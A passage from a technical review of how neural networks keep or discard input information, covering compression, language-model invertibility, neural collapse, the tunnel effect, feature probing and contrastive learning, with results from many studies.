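Their simplest case is a single tanh neuron with four possible input values. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs separate and carry more information about the input. Then the outputs for the first class reach the lower limit of tanh one after another, and the information drops each time outputs merge. Four fully distinguishable inputs carry 2 bits, and once the three have merged,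 0.81 bits remain.

The original tanh network also compressed when noise was added. In its fifth layer, information about the input rose for the first 28 passes and began to fall around pass 80, when inputs of the same class started to cluster. So compression can occur when this information is well defined. ReLU versions showed almost no compression because their activations could keep spreading to higher values.

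Compression did not improve performance in this experiment. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the tanh network with a penalty that kept neurons away from their limits. The clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% before. In the network that compressed, the loss on new examples began to rise after about 3,200 passes while compression continued. A one-point difference on a toy task is weak evidence that compression does harm, but it shows that the network did not need compression. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the causal link between compression and generalisation as in doubt, citing networks that generalise well without clear compression and others that compress but generalise poorly.

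The other way is to build the rounding into the network. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that rounded every activation to one of a fixed number of values. Later layers received only the rounded values, so the researchers could calculate the information exactly. In contrast, when researchers bin the activations of a finished network, its later layers can still use the detail that the bins hide.

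They found a fitting phase in every layer and compression in the output layer. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. So neither the original observation nor Saxe and colleagues' failure to find compression with ReLU was merely a measurement error. Larger networks showed no compression even with coarse rounding. Ten neurons with 16 possible values each can take 2⁴⁰ states, so 4,096 inputs are unlikely to share one.

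Compression near the output does not necessarily extend to earlier layers. This is useful for self-supervised methods that add a projection head before the loss and remove it after training. The projection head is a set of extra layers that can act as a bottleneck.

For classifiers, the clustering has a well-studied geometric form called neural collapse, in which each class's last-layer features shrink towards a single point. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links neural collapse to compression by using the variation of representations within a class to set an upper bound on how much information they keep about the input beyond what the label requires.

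### Good performance without loss

Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can perform well without losing information in its hidden layers. Their image classifier, i-RevNet, can be run backwards from its last hidden layer to recover the original image, and it performed about as well as comparable ordinary networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Networks of this kind get their reversibility from the way each layer is built. A layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

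y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂) and y₂ = x₂,

where F can be any function, however complicated. To undo the step, compute x₁ = y₁ − F(y₂). Only the final step, which turns the last representation into class scores, discards anything. Every irrelevant detail of the photograph is still present in the layer before it.

Language models keep their inputs distinct without any such design. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, smooth nonlinearities such as tanh or GELU, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and gradient steps with a step size between 0 and 1. The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. Under these assumptions the function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.

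The difference between the two prompts' representations can't be zero for every setting of the weights. One can, for instance, set an attention head to copy the first token (a word or part of a word) at which the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation (a collision). A gradient step can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either. Collisions occur only if someone deliberately constructs them, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

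The researchers looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, counting two prompts as a collision if their final states were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, the smallest distance was 0.62. They also took the ten prompts with the closest final states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model without finding a collision.

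Their algorithm recovers a prompt from left to right. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm tries candidates for the next token until the model reproduces the recorded state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The last state alone also identifies the prompt, but they left efficient recovery from that state to future work.

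*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates these two senses of invertibility and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a practical way to invert it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the existence of a unique answer as settled and the amount of computation needed to find it as the open problem.

The theorem holds for both trained and untrained models, so we can't use it to learn what training does to the input. It does show that exact information loss is the wrong test, because a language model's result would be the same whatever its objective. Testing for strictly hidden information has the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from internal states to the model's next-token probabilities, so at unlimited precision the output depends on every detail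 of the prompt and nothing is strictly hidden.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much imprecision a set of prompts can tolerate. They stay distinct under any error smaller than half the smallest distance between their states. Rounding each of d activations to multiples of δ is therefore safe if δ is below that distance divided by √d. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per state, a smallest distance of 0.62 allows steps of up to about 0.0097.

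In tests on Llama and Qwen models, he found no collisions when he rounded the activations to 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and tracked the distances between its closest prompts, adjusted for overall scale. These distances showed no steady trend during training, so he found no sign of a compression phase by this measure.

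In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from the model's hidden states, and none after adding noise scaled to how sensitive the model's predictions were to each activation. But none of the 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise he tested gave even moderate privacy while keeping the states moderately useful for prediction.

### What a limited decoder can recover

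Usable information can fall even when no input is strictly lost, but recent measurements of how far it falls still depend on the method. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found that binning and a smoother estimator led to different conclusions about ResNets, a common family of image networks, and that the smoother estimator's results had no interpretable pattern. BERT, when trained further on a new task, showed quick fitting followed by slow, slight compression.

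*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes large language model training as lossy compression and notes that earlier work had not tested sequence models for the two phases. That description is compatible with the theorem about distinct states, since a model can give prompts that differ only in details states that are indistinguishable at any realistic precision, even though the exact states differ.

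In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used linear reconstruction instead of mutual information to study convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same weights to each small patch of their input. For every layer, they trained a linear decoder to rebuild the patches from the layer's output, and measured the fraction of the patches' variance that it recovered. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, this fraction fell from about 1.0 at the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer.

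Architecture explains much of that fall. The most consistent predictor was the number of directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of outputs the layer uses to describe them. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers fed the same patches through a layer with random weights. The decoder recovered less from the trained layer than from the random one in 10 of the 13 models (four of the 13 were trained on smaller images). The average differences were modest, from 0.10 less to 0.04 more, and in four of the ten they were no larger than 0.01, about as much as changing the decoder could produce. Larger decoders also recovered more from the narrow layers, so some of the apparent loss comes from the linear decoder's weakness.

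The small net effect of training on recovery combines two larger effects that partly cancel out. When Spiridonov and colleagues adjusted random layers so that each neuron was active as often as its trained counterpart, recovery fell in all 13 models. Recovery rose in 11 models when they copied only the directions to which the trained weights respond.

The decoder's score also depended on the number of classes. In one architecture, it recovered 98% of the variance at the last convolutional layer when the network sorted images into 10 classes, and 75% when it sorted them into 100. Random weights in that layer produced nearly the same gap, so the difference came from the patches that reached the layer. With only 10 classes, those patches probably varied in fewer directions and were easier to reconstruct. A high score this deep in a network can therefore mean that earlier layers had already discarded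 detail.

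## Supervised classification: what labels remove and what survives

A label for one of ten equally common classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while an uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits. A classifier could in principle discard everything except those 3.3 bits before its readout. In practice, supervised training shrinks the differences between images of the same class, mostly in the last layers and mostly on the training images, but often leaves enough of those differences for a new readout to use.

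### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets until long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is still positive at that point and keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. During this late stage, the last-layer features (the activations that enter the readout) moved towards a simple geometric arrangement called neural collapse.

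To describe it, let h be the features of one training image, μ_c the average features of class c, μ_G the average over all classes, and C the number of classes. Two tables of numbers summarise the spread:

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, the spread within classes

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ, the spread between classes.

| Property | What happens | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The features of each class shrink to their average | Σ_W → 0 |
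| NC2 | The class averages, measured from μ_G, reach equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible | cosine between any two → −1/(C−1) |
| NC3 | The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's average | W becomes proportional to the averages |
| NC4 | The network picks the class whose average is nearest | prediction → the c with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ |

With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Researchers also use these measures on self-supervised models and on classes they have made a network forget.

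NC1 bears most directly on task-irrelevant information, because whatever separates two images of the same class is information that the label does not need. Papyan and colleagues measured it as

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W·Σ_B†)/C,

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries and Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts it along the directions in which the class averages differ and is zero along all others. Suppose two classes have averages at +1 and −1 on a single axis, and each has variance s² around its average. Then NC1 is s²/2. A value of 0.05 means that s² is 0.1, and with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, the Gaussian channel formula gives 1.7 bits about where an image lies within its class (taking that position as Gaussian). At an NC1 of 0.004, 0.4 bits remain. A small NC1 is therefore compatible with a fair amount of recoverable detail.

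The formula can also give zero when irrelevant information survives. For example, a representation might hold the class, as +1 or −1, in one slot and an irrelevant b with variance 1 in a second. The class averages differ only in the first slot, so the pseudo-inverse gives the second slot no weight, and NC1 is exactly zero even though b is fully intact. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) avoids this by dividing the average squared distance of images from their class average by the average squared distance of class averages from the centre. This ratio is 1 for the same two slots.

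### Why one point per class

A simplified problem explains why training would pull a class together. Forget that a network computes the features, and let each training image i have a feature vector hᵢ that can move anywhere. Researchers call this the unconstrained features model. The quantity to minimise is

average of [ℓ(W·hᵢ, yᵢ) + (α/2)·‖hᵢ‖²] + (β/2)·‖W‖²,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, yᵢ the label, W the readout weights, and α and β set the strength of the penalties on large numbers.

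Replacing every feature vector in a class with the class average never raises the cross-entropy loss, because that loss is convex in the features. If the vectors differed, it also lowers the penalty, because the average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their average plus their variance. At the minimum, therefore, all feature vectors in a class are identical. For example, two images of one class might have features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a readout that gives the second coordinate zero weight. Moving both to (1, 0) leaves every output unchanged and cuts the total squared length from 2.5 to 2.

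Without the penalty, the ±0.5 would stay, because the loss has no gradient in a slot that the readout ignores. Cross-entropy alone doesn't determine how the features are arranged either. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's in a two-class problem, the loss is 0.0067, and doubling the readout weights lowers it to 0.00005 without moving any features. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary classifiers fail to collapse fully because of this freedom to rescale. They cite earlier proofs that the full geometry is optimal for classes of equal size, and that penalising features, weights and biases together removes the freedom.

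Real training rarely penalises features directly. Weight decay penalises the weights that produce them, and all images share those weights, so the argument applies only roughly. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well it applies in about 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. Strong collapse appeared only with weight decay, whichever optimiser they used.

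Part of their explanation concerns the sum of the readout's weight vectors over the classes. This sum must be zero if the readout lines up with the class averages and those averages are centred on zero. For one image, the cross-entropy gradient on the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)·h, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p and y add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero and the loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum at its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it, just as it left v unchanged in the two-slot example once w was zero.

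The popular optimisers Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, which breaks the cancellation. Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before rescaling, and AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate operation. On a ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, Zhao and colleagues measured these final values, where lower means more collapsed:

| Optimiser | NC1 | Fall in NC1 since the start | NC3 |
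|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 99.5% | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 97.2% | 0.78 |

They conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse, which is right for the full geometry, and they prove a version of this for a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. But the spread within classes, which is the property that concerns irrelevant information, still fell by 97% under AdamW, so on that property the optimisers differ in degree. Two of their SGD runs that differed only in momentum (the share of each step carried over into the next) reached almost exactly the same training loss with clearly different collapse measures, so you can't infer from the loss alone how much spread is left.

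### Training images and new ones

In the simplified model, the features of each training image can be adjusted independently, but the trained weights determine the features of any new image.

Hui and colleagues trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, then measured the within-class spread ratio on training and test images. The ratio fell to nearly zero on the training images in many settings, though not on all datasets, but it never did on the test images. They also tried a looser criterion, under which a test image could land on any of C points, even the wrong one, and the test features did not meet this criterion either. When they used more training images, the test features became more tightly clustered and the training features less so, at least at the point where they stopped training. They conclude that collapse is mainly an effect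 of optimisation.

The reported benefits of neural collapse for accuracy are modest. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between when training error reached zero and the end of training. Accuracy fell for two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, their largest dataset.

Someone who probes activations from the training images may find almost no detail that distinguishes images within a class and wrongly conclude that the network discards such detail from all photographs.

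Even on training images, the leftover spread has some structure. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers. NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). They also computed the correlations between pairs of units within each class, which describe the shape of the remaining spread regardless of its size. When they split a class in half at random, the disagreement between the two halves' correlations had grown by a factor of 14 to 242 since the start of training. Part of this growth came from units that output zero for an entire class, but on three of the four datasets most of it remained after correcting for them. The spread therefore changes shape as it shrinks. However, such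 an unstable shape is poor evidence that orderly detail survives, and the study didn't test whether a probe could read anything from the spread.

### The tunnel

NC1 describes only the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied the earlier layers by attaching a linear probe for the task's own labels to every layer of a trained image classifier. They recorded the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

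| Network | Dataset | First layer at 95% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

In the VGG network, the first seven layers produce nearly all of the separation between the ten classes. The remaining twelve layers, called the tunnel, barely improve the probe's accuracy but compress the representation. The measure of compression is the number of directions in which the activations have more than a thousandth of the largest variance in any direction. In the fully connected and VGG networks, that number fell across the tunnel to roughly the number of classes. ResNets kept more directions and showed a less regular pattern.

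A thousandth of the variance is about 3% of the standard deviation, so a direction below the cut-off may still hold information that a precise measurement could recover. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test, fitting linear probes to networks trained on CIFAR-10 to tell apart ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had never had to separate. In most cases, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell, so a linear classifier could extract less and less of the information that the original labels had not required.

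The length of the tunnel depends on how much information the network needs to predict the labels. Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the working part. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel and made performance on new data drop earlier, while using more training images made no clear difference. The effect of class count fits the reconstruction results of Spiridonov and colleagues, in which detail disappeared at different depths in networks with 10 and 100 classes.

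### How often networks collapse

The classic demonstrations used networks trained for hundreds of passes over small, clean datasets. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC1 under more ordinary conditions, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets. After an early drop, NC1 stayed roughly level and did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. The values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

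For ResNet-50, they defined the features as the 100,352 numbers in the network's final map (2,048 channels at 49 positions), before the network averages over positions. The readout receives only the 2,048 averages. Two photographs with the same object in different corners can produce different maps but the same averages, so collapse could be further along at the readout than in the features they measured.

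Koromilas and colleagues also found incomplete collapse, this time in networks trained from scratch. They measured the effective number of directions in which each class's features still varied, which equals k when the features vary equally in k directions. With cross-entropy, this number was 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 class averages were far from evenly arranged, covering an effective 57 of 99 possible directions. The researchers then scaled the features and the readout's weight vectors to length 1, so that only angles could affect the loss. They trained with a loss that pulls each image towards its own class's vector and pushes images of other classes away. Variation within classes fell to 4.0 directions on CIFAR-10 and 11.4 on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 averages covered all 99.

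Counting directions does not measure a cluster's size, since a cluster a thousand times smaller has the same count. But their measure of distance between images of the same class agrees with the count, falling on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 0.16. Ordinary cross-entropy training thus leaves a good deal of variation inside each class, although full collapse would be optimal in theory.

### What collapse costs a new task

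Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and collapses completely, so that it maps every image to one of two points. Hui and colleagues point out that no new readout can then exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes. The readout must give the same answer for all five classes in a group, and that answer is correct for at most one of them.

Real networks stop short of that limit, and the researchers tested whether partial collapse hurts performance on a later task. They trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell animals from vehicles, saved copies during training, and then fine-tuned each copy to recognize the individual classes. Copies with more collapse on the first task were less accurate on the second. However, those copies had also trained longer on the coarse labels, so something other than collapse could have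 contributed.

The results of Koromilas and colleagues seem to contradict this. They froze networks trained with each loss and fitted new linear classifiers on eight other image datasets. Networks trained with the loss that produced the most collapse on CIFAR averaged 70.7, compared with 67.0 for cross-entropy, and their accuracy on car models was 38.1% rather than 25.9%. But collapse on its own predicts little about transfer, since a method that fixes the readout in the ideal collapsed arrangement from the start also produced more collapse than cross-entropy on CIFAR, yet averaged only 54.6 in the same comparison.

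The number of classes probably explains much of the disagreement. If a network collapses two classes onto two points, it has only one direction with which to describe a new photograph. With a thousand classes it can have 999, and it places an unfamiliar car according to the car's resemblance to each class. Losing the differences within "sports car" may do little harm if the new task is to tell flowers apart, but it does harm when the task depends on those differences. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may struggle with finer subdivisions of a class.

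### Shape, texture and colour

Collapse is a measure of total spread, so it doesn't show which facts about an image have been lost. To find out, researchers need images in which they control every fact. Hermann and Lampinen built two such datasets. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Each Navon image shows a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture.

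They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features while the others varied independently of it. In a colour classifier's training set, every shape appeared in every colour, so shape did not help predict colour. They kept the version of each network that did best on images with unseen values of the other features. They then froze it and fitted linear probes for all the features to its upper layers, and did the same with an untrained network.

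Even before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. On the Navon images, it identified both letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. The figure for an untrained ResNet-50 was about 25%. Scores for every feature were lower in the untrained AlexNet's fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones.

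In both architectures, training made the feature that the network had to name easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless its score was already perfect. The irrelevant features became harder to decode. Their scores stayed above chance but fell from one layer to the next. Training on labels therefore removed some, but not all, of the irrelevant information that a random network would have passed on.

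The experiment combined several conditions that can shrink an irrelevant feature and doesn't separate their effects. The researchers trained the networks with weight decay and small batches, and they narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units for Trifeature, so features had to share limited capacity. The image probes were also linear, so they may have missed some of the remaining information.

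### When two features give the same answer

Sometimes more than one feature predicts the label. In another set of Trifeature images, Hermann and Lampinen tied shape to colour, so that every triangle was red, for instance, and either feature was enough to identify the class. After training, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to decode than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly. When they tied shape to texture instead, shape was easier to decode than texture after training, and in one layer texture was harder to decode than in the untrained network. In both pairs, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards.

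They then made the second feature match the first only some of the time. The second feature's decodability stayed flat, at or below its level in an untrained network, and rose slightly above that level only when the features matched 90% of the time. The network therefore did not retain the second feature in proportion to how useful it was.

An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. The researchers gave a small fully connected network strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the second half contained a difficult one, which a linear layer cannot compute because it requires comparing digits (an exclusive-or). The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy one matched it 80% of the time, the network's answers depended mainly on the easy one, which lowered its accuracy.

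Probes could decode the difficult feature well only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The easy feature remained fairly decodable even when it was useless, and probes could decode individual input digits with about 80% accuracy whether or not they mattered. This suggests that a network can also lack a feature, here the exclusive-or, because it never computed it, even while carrying many of the digits needed to do so. The network probably learns the easy feature faster, which reduces its errors and therefore the gradient for learning the difficult one.

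Comparing whole representations would have missed this. A network trained to report both features had activations arranged almost like those of a network trained only on the easy feature, even though the first network also encoded the difficult one.

### Fine labels under coarse training

Kleinman and colleagues tracked task-irrelevant information in a network during training. They numbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a ResNet-18 only to predict whether an image's class number was odd or even. That label carries 1 bit of information. The exact class carries 3.3 bits, 2.3 of which don't help with the task. At regular intervals, they trained a small neural network to predict the exact class from the ResNet's last layer, and calculated the usable information from the small network's loss on test images.

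At first the network gained information about the exact class that the task did not require, presumably because recognising a frog helps determine that its class number is even. Around the hundredth pass through the data, this information fell, ending near 1 bit, which is all the odd-or-even answer provides. This is close to the two-point case above, in which the classes within each group cannot be told apart.

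Whether the information fell depended on the training settings. It fell when the starting learning rate (the step size) was 0.05 or more, but at 0.01 it rose and then stayed. It also fell with batches of up to 128 images, but not with larger ones. The loss was the same in every case. Odd-or-even accuracy on new images was also similar, at 96.5%, 96.8% and 95.8% for learning rates of 0.075, 0.05 and 0.01, so it would have given little hint that one network still held the exact classes and another had lost them.

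The earlier account of batch noise predicts this pattern, but the networks may simply not have trained for long enough. A smaller step size makes less progress per step, and larger batches mean fewer steps for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the fall might have come later if training had continued. The result shows that a network can be accurate while it still retains the fine labels, but it does not show whether the network would eventually discard them.

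Two further experiments limit how far the pattern extends. A different architecture lost much of the fine information but not all of it. On CIFAR-100, with 20 coarse groups of five related classes, the information about exact classes did not visibly rise and then fall, although the network ended with little beyond the coarse labels. The results may also depend on how the decoder was trained. If it learned from the same images as the classifier, it would have had few differences to learn from once their representations had collapsed, and could have missed differences that survive among new images.

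The starting weights had a lasting effect. In a simpler task, a network was given a chequerboard of red and green squares and two coloured targets, one on each side, and had to choose the side whose target matched the more common colour. It needed the colour to work out the side, but its last layer needed only the side. A small network that started from random weights ended with almost no usable information about colour in that layer. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained it for 20 passes to report the colour, and then switched to the usual task, colour stayed decodable to the end. Longer training on colour left more colour information. The effect of a label on information it doesn't require therefore depends on whether the network had already learned to represent that information.

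### Useful features with too little weight

Engineers sometimes use the information that survives. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network must classify birds as land or water species, and most birds appear against the matching background. With standard training, the network relies on the background and often misclassifies a water bird in a forest. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

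Last-layer retraining is a remedy that takes little compute. Engineers freeze the trained network and replace its readout with a new one fitted to held-out images, ideally with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The layers below the readout don't change, so if accuracy on water birds in forests rises, the frozen representation must already have contained enough information about the bird itself to allow it.

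A readout can underuse the information it receives. Suppose the layer stores the background exactly, along with a signal about the bird's shape that is right 90% of the time, and the background matches the species in 95% of the training photographs. If the two make their errors independently, the best linear readout weights each one by its log-odds, which gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the shape. The readout therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, so the network is right on every bird in front of its usual background and wrong on every other bird. Retraining the readout on a balanced set, where the background matches the species only half the time, leaves the representation unchanged but reduces the background's weight to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The new readout follows the shape and is right 90% of the time on both groups of birds.

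Hill and colleagues asked why retraining the readout on held-out images had seemed to work even when those images were as unbalanced as the training set. They first proposed that neural collapse had damaged the original readout and that the held-out images repaired it because they had not collapsed. Their NC1 measurements were evidence against this, so they varied the balance of the held-out set from 1 minority example for every 20 majority examples up to equal numbers. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced.

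In the same experiment, retraining only the readout at a given balance produced a worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained at that balance, most strikingly on a dataset of online comments. The frozen networks should have done much worse if unbalanced training had destroyed the information about the minority groups, so the features were present but carried too little weight.

The original output still depended on the bird to some degree, so information about the bird was not strictly hidden. The useful features may also have come from pretraining, since the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet or on large amounts of text. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds, where the background is always available as an easier clue, might resemble the Trifeature networks that learned colour and retained less information about shape as training went on.

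### Where and when the information goes

Networks lose the most information near the output. Hui and colleagues measured the spread within classes in all three hidden layers of a small digit classifier. The last layer collapsed first and most, the middle layer later and less, and the first layer least. They call the result preliminary, but it agrees with the position of the tunnel and with the Trifeature networks, where irrelevant features were most decodable in the earliest layer tested. Labels don't explain all of this decline across layers, since the untrained AlexNet showed one too.

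When a network appears to lose information depends on what one measures. In the VGG network that Masarczyk and colleagues followed, the deeper layers dropped to about as many main directions as there were classes within the first 75 training steps, and stayed there. The odd-or-even network lost its information about exact classes around the hundredth pass through the training data, nearly 40,000 steps in. These findings come from different networks, but they are compatible, because a layer with few directions can still hold a lot of information. Even a single number can take ten distinguishable values. Training seems to restrict the directions early and remove the differences along them much later. The representations of the training images keep collapsing even after the network classifies all of those images correctly.

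The tunnel's layers contribute to the answer even as they discard detail. Their weights changed much less during training than those of earlier layers, yet accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values. The best place to look for a fact that training on the labels did not reward is therefore the layers just before the tunnel, and sometimes a copy of the network saved before training was complete.

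## Self-supervised learning: agreement, reconstruction and next-token prediction

In supervised training, the labels determine which differences between inputs affect the loss. Self-supervised training has no labels, so the designer determines which information is irrelevant by choosing the training task. One common task is to produce matching representations of two altered copies of an image, which makes whatever the alterations change irrelevant. Another is to fill in hidden parts of an image, so facts that barely affect the hidden pixels have little effect on the loss. Language models predict the next token of a text, and almost any fact in a text can help predict something later in it.

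### Agreement between altered views

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which many later studies use as their test case. It takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A large network called the backbone turns each view into a representation h. The projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, turns h into z. For views i and j of the same image, the loss is

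−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ,zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ,zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself, and the temperature τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the two views of an image move together and when views of different images move apart. After training, engineers throw the head away and use h.

A short calculation shows what this does to anything the alterations vary. Cosine similarity ignores length, so scale every z to length 1. Let V be the variance of z across the views of one image, added up over all slots. Two independent views then lie an average squared distance of 2V apart. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2·sim, so

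average sim(zᵢ,zⱼ) = 1 − V.

Any change the alterations make to z lowers the similarity that training maximizes. In a classifier, the gradient reaches an irrelevant slot only through the readout's weight on that slot, but here the loss depends directly on every slot of z.

Spreading the views out also moves different images apart, which the loss rewards, so the penalty could in principle cancel. It doesn't in a simple case. Let z = (√(1−u)·c, √u·t), where c is +1 or −1 depending on the image, t is +1 or −1 depending on the alteration, and u is the share of z given to the alteration. With a large batch, the average loss is, up to a constant,

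−(1−u)/τ + ln cosh((1−u)/τ) + ln cosh(u/τ).

This increases with u at every temperature (at τ = 0.5, from −0.68 at u = 0 to −0.13 at u = 0.5), so the best z contains no information about the alteration.

The choice of alterations also determines which shortcuts the network can use. Crops of the same photograph usually share a range of colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart. A network trained with cropping alone can therefore match views by colour and learn little else. Increasing the colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength raised the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on h from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

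### What the projection head absorbs

Chen and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to detect, from either h or z, which alteration an image had undergone. They made h and z the same size, 2,048 numbers, so that z would not lose information merely by being narrower. For each of the last three rows below, they added that row's alteration to SimCLR's training, so the loss penalised any trace of it in z.

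| What the probe detects | Guessing | From h, before the head | From z, after the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation nearly fits the definition of hidden information, because the backbone's representation contains it but the head's output hardly depends on it. As in the two-slot example, the head discards this information by bringing its weights on rotation close to zero, and the loss then stops training the backbone to remove it.

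The shielding may be incomplete, since a probe identified the rotation correctly from h only two times in three. The table doesn't include a backbone trained without rotated views, so it can't show whether training caused that shortfall.

SimCLR's colour distortion turns some views grey, which penalises z for encoding whether an image is grey. Unexpectedly, a classifier can still predict this from z, with 87% of the possible gain over guessing. One possible reason is that distorted colour still helps to match two coloured views. If the network keeps colour in z for this purpose, grey images will be distinguishable there too. Whatever the cause, penalising a network for encoding a fact does not guarantee that the fact is removed, even at the layer where the penalty applies.

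On ImageNet, a linear classifier was more than ten percentage points more accurate on h than on z. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the head removes facts that later tasks need, such as the colour and orientation of objects. If so, the gap should depend on how well the training pairs suit the later task. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, tested this by keeping SimCLR's loss and changing which images counted as a matching pair:

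- In the standard version, a pair was two views of one image, and a linear probe on the backbone beat one on the head's output by a wide margin, up to about 30 points on ImageNet.
- When a pair was two images that an earlier self-supervised model had placed close together, the backbone's advantage shrank considerably on several tasks.
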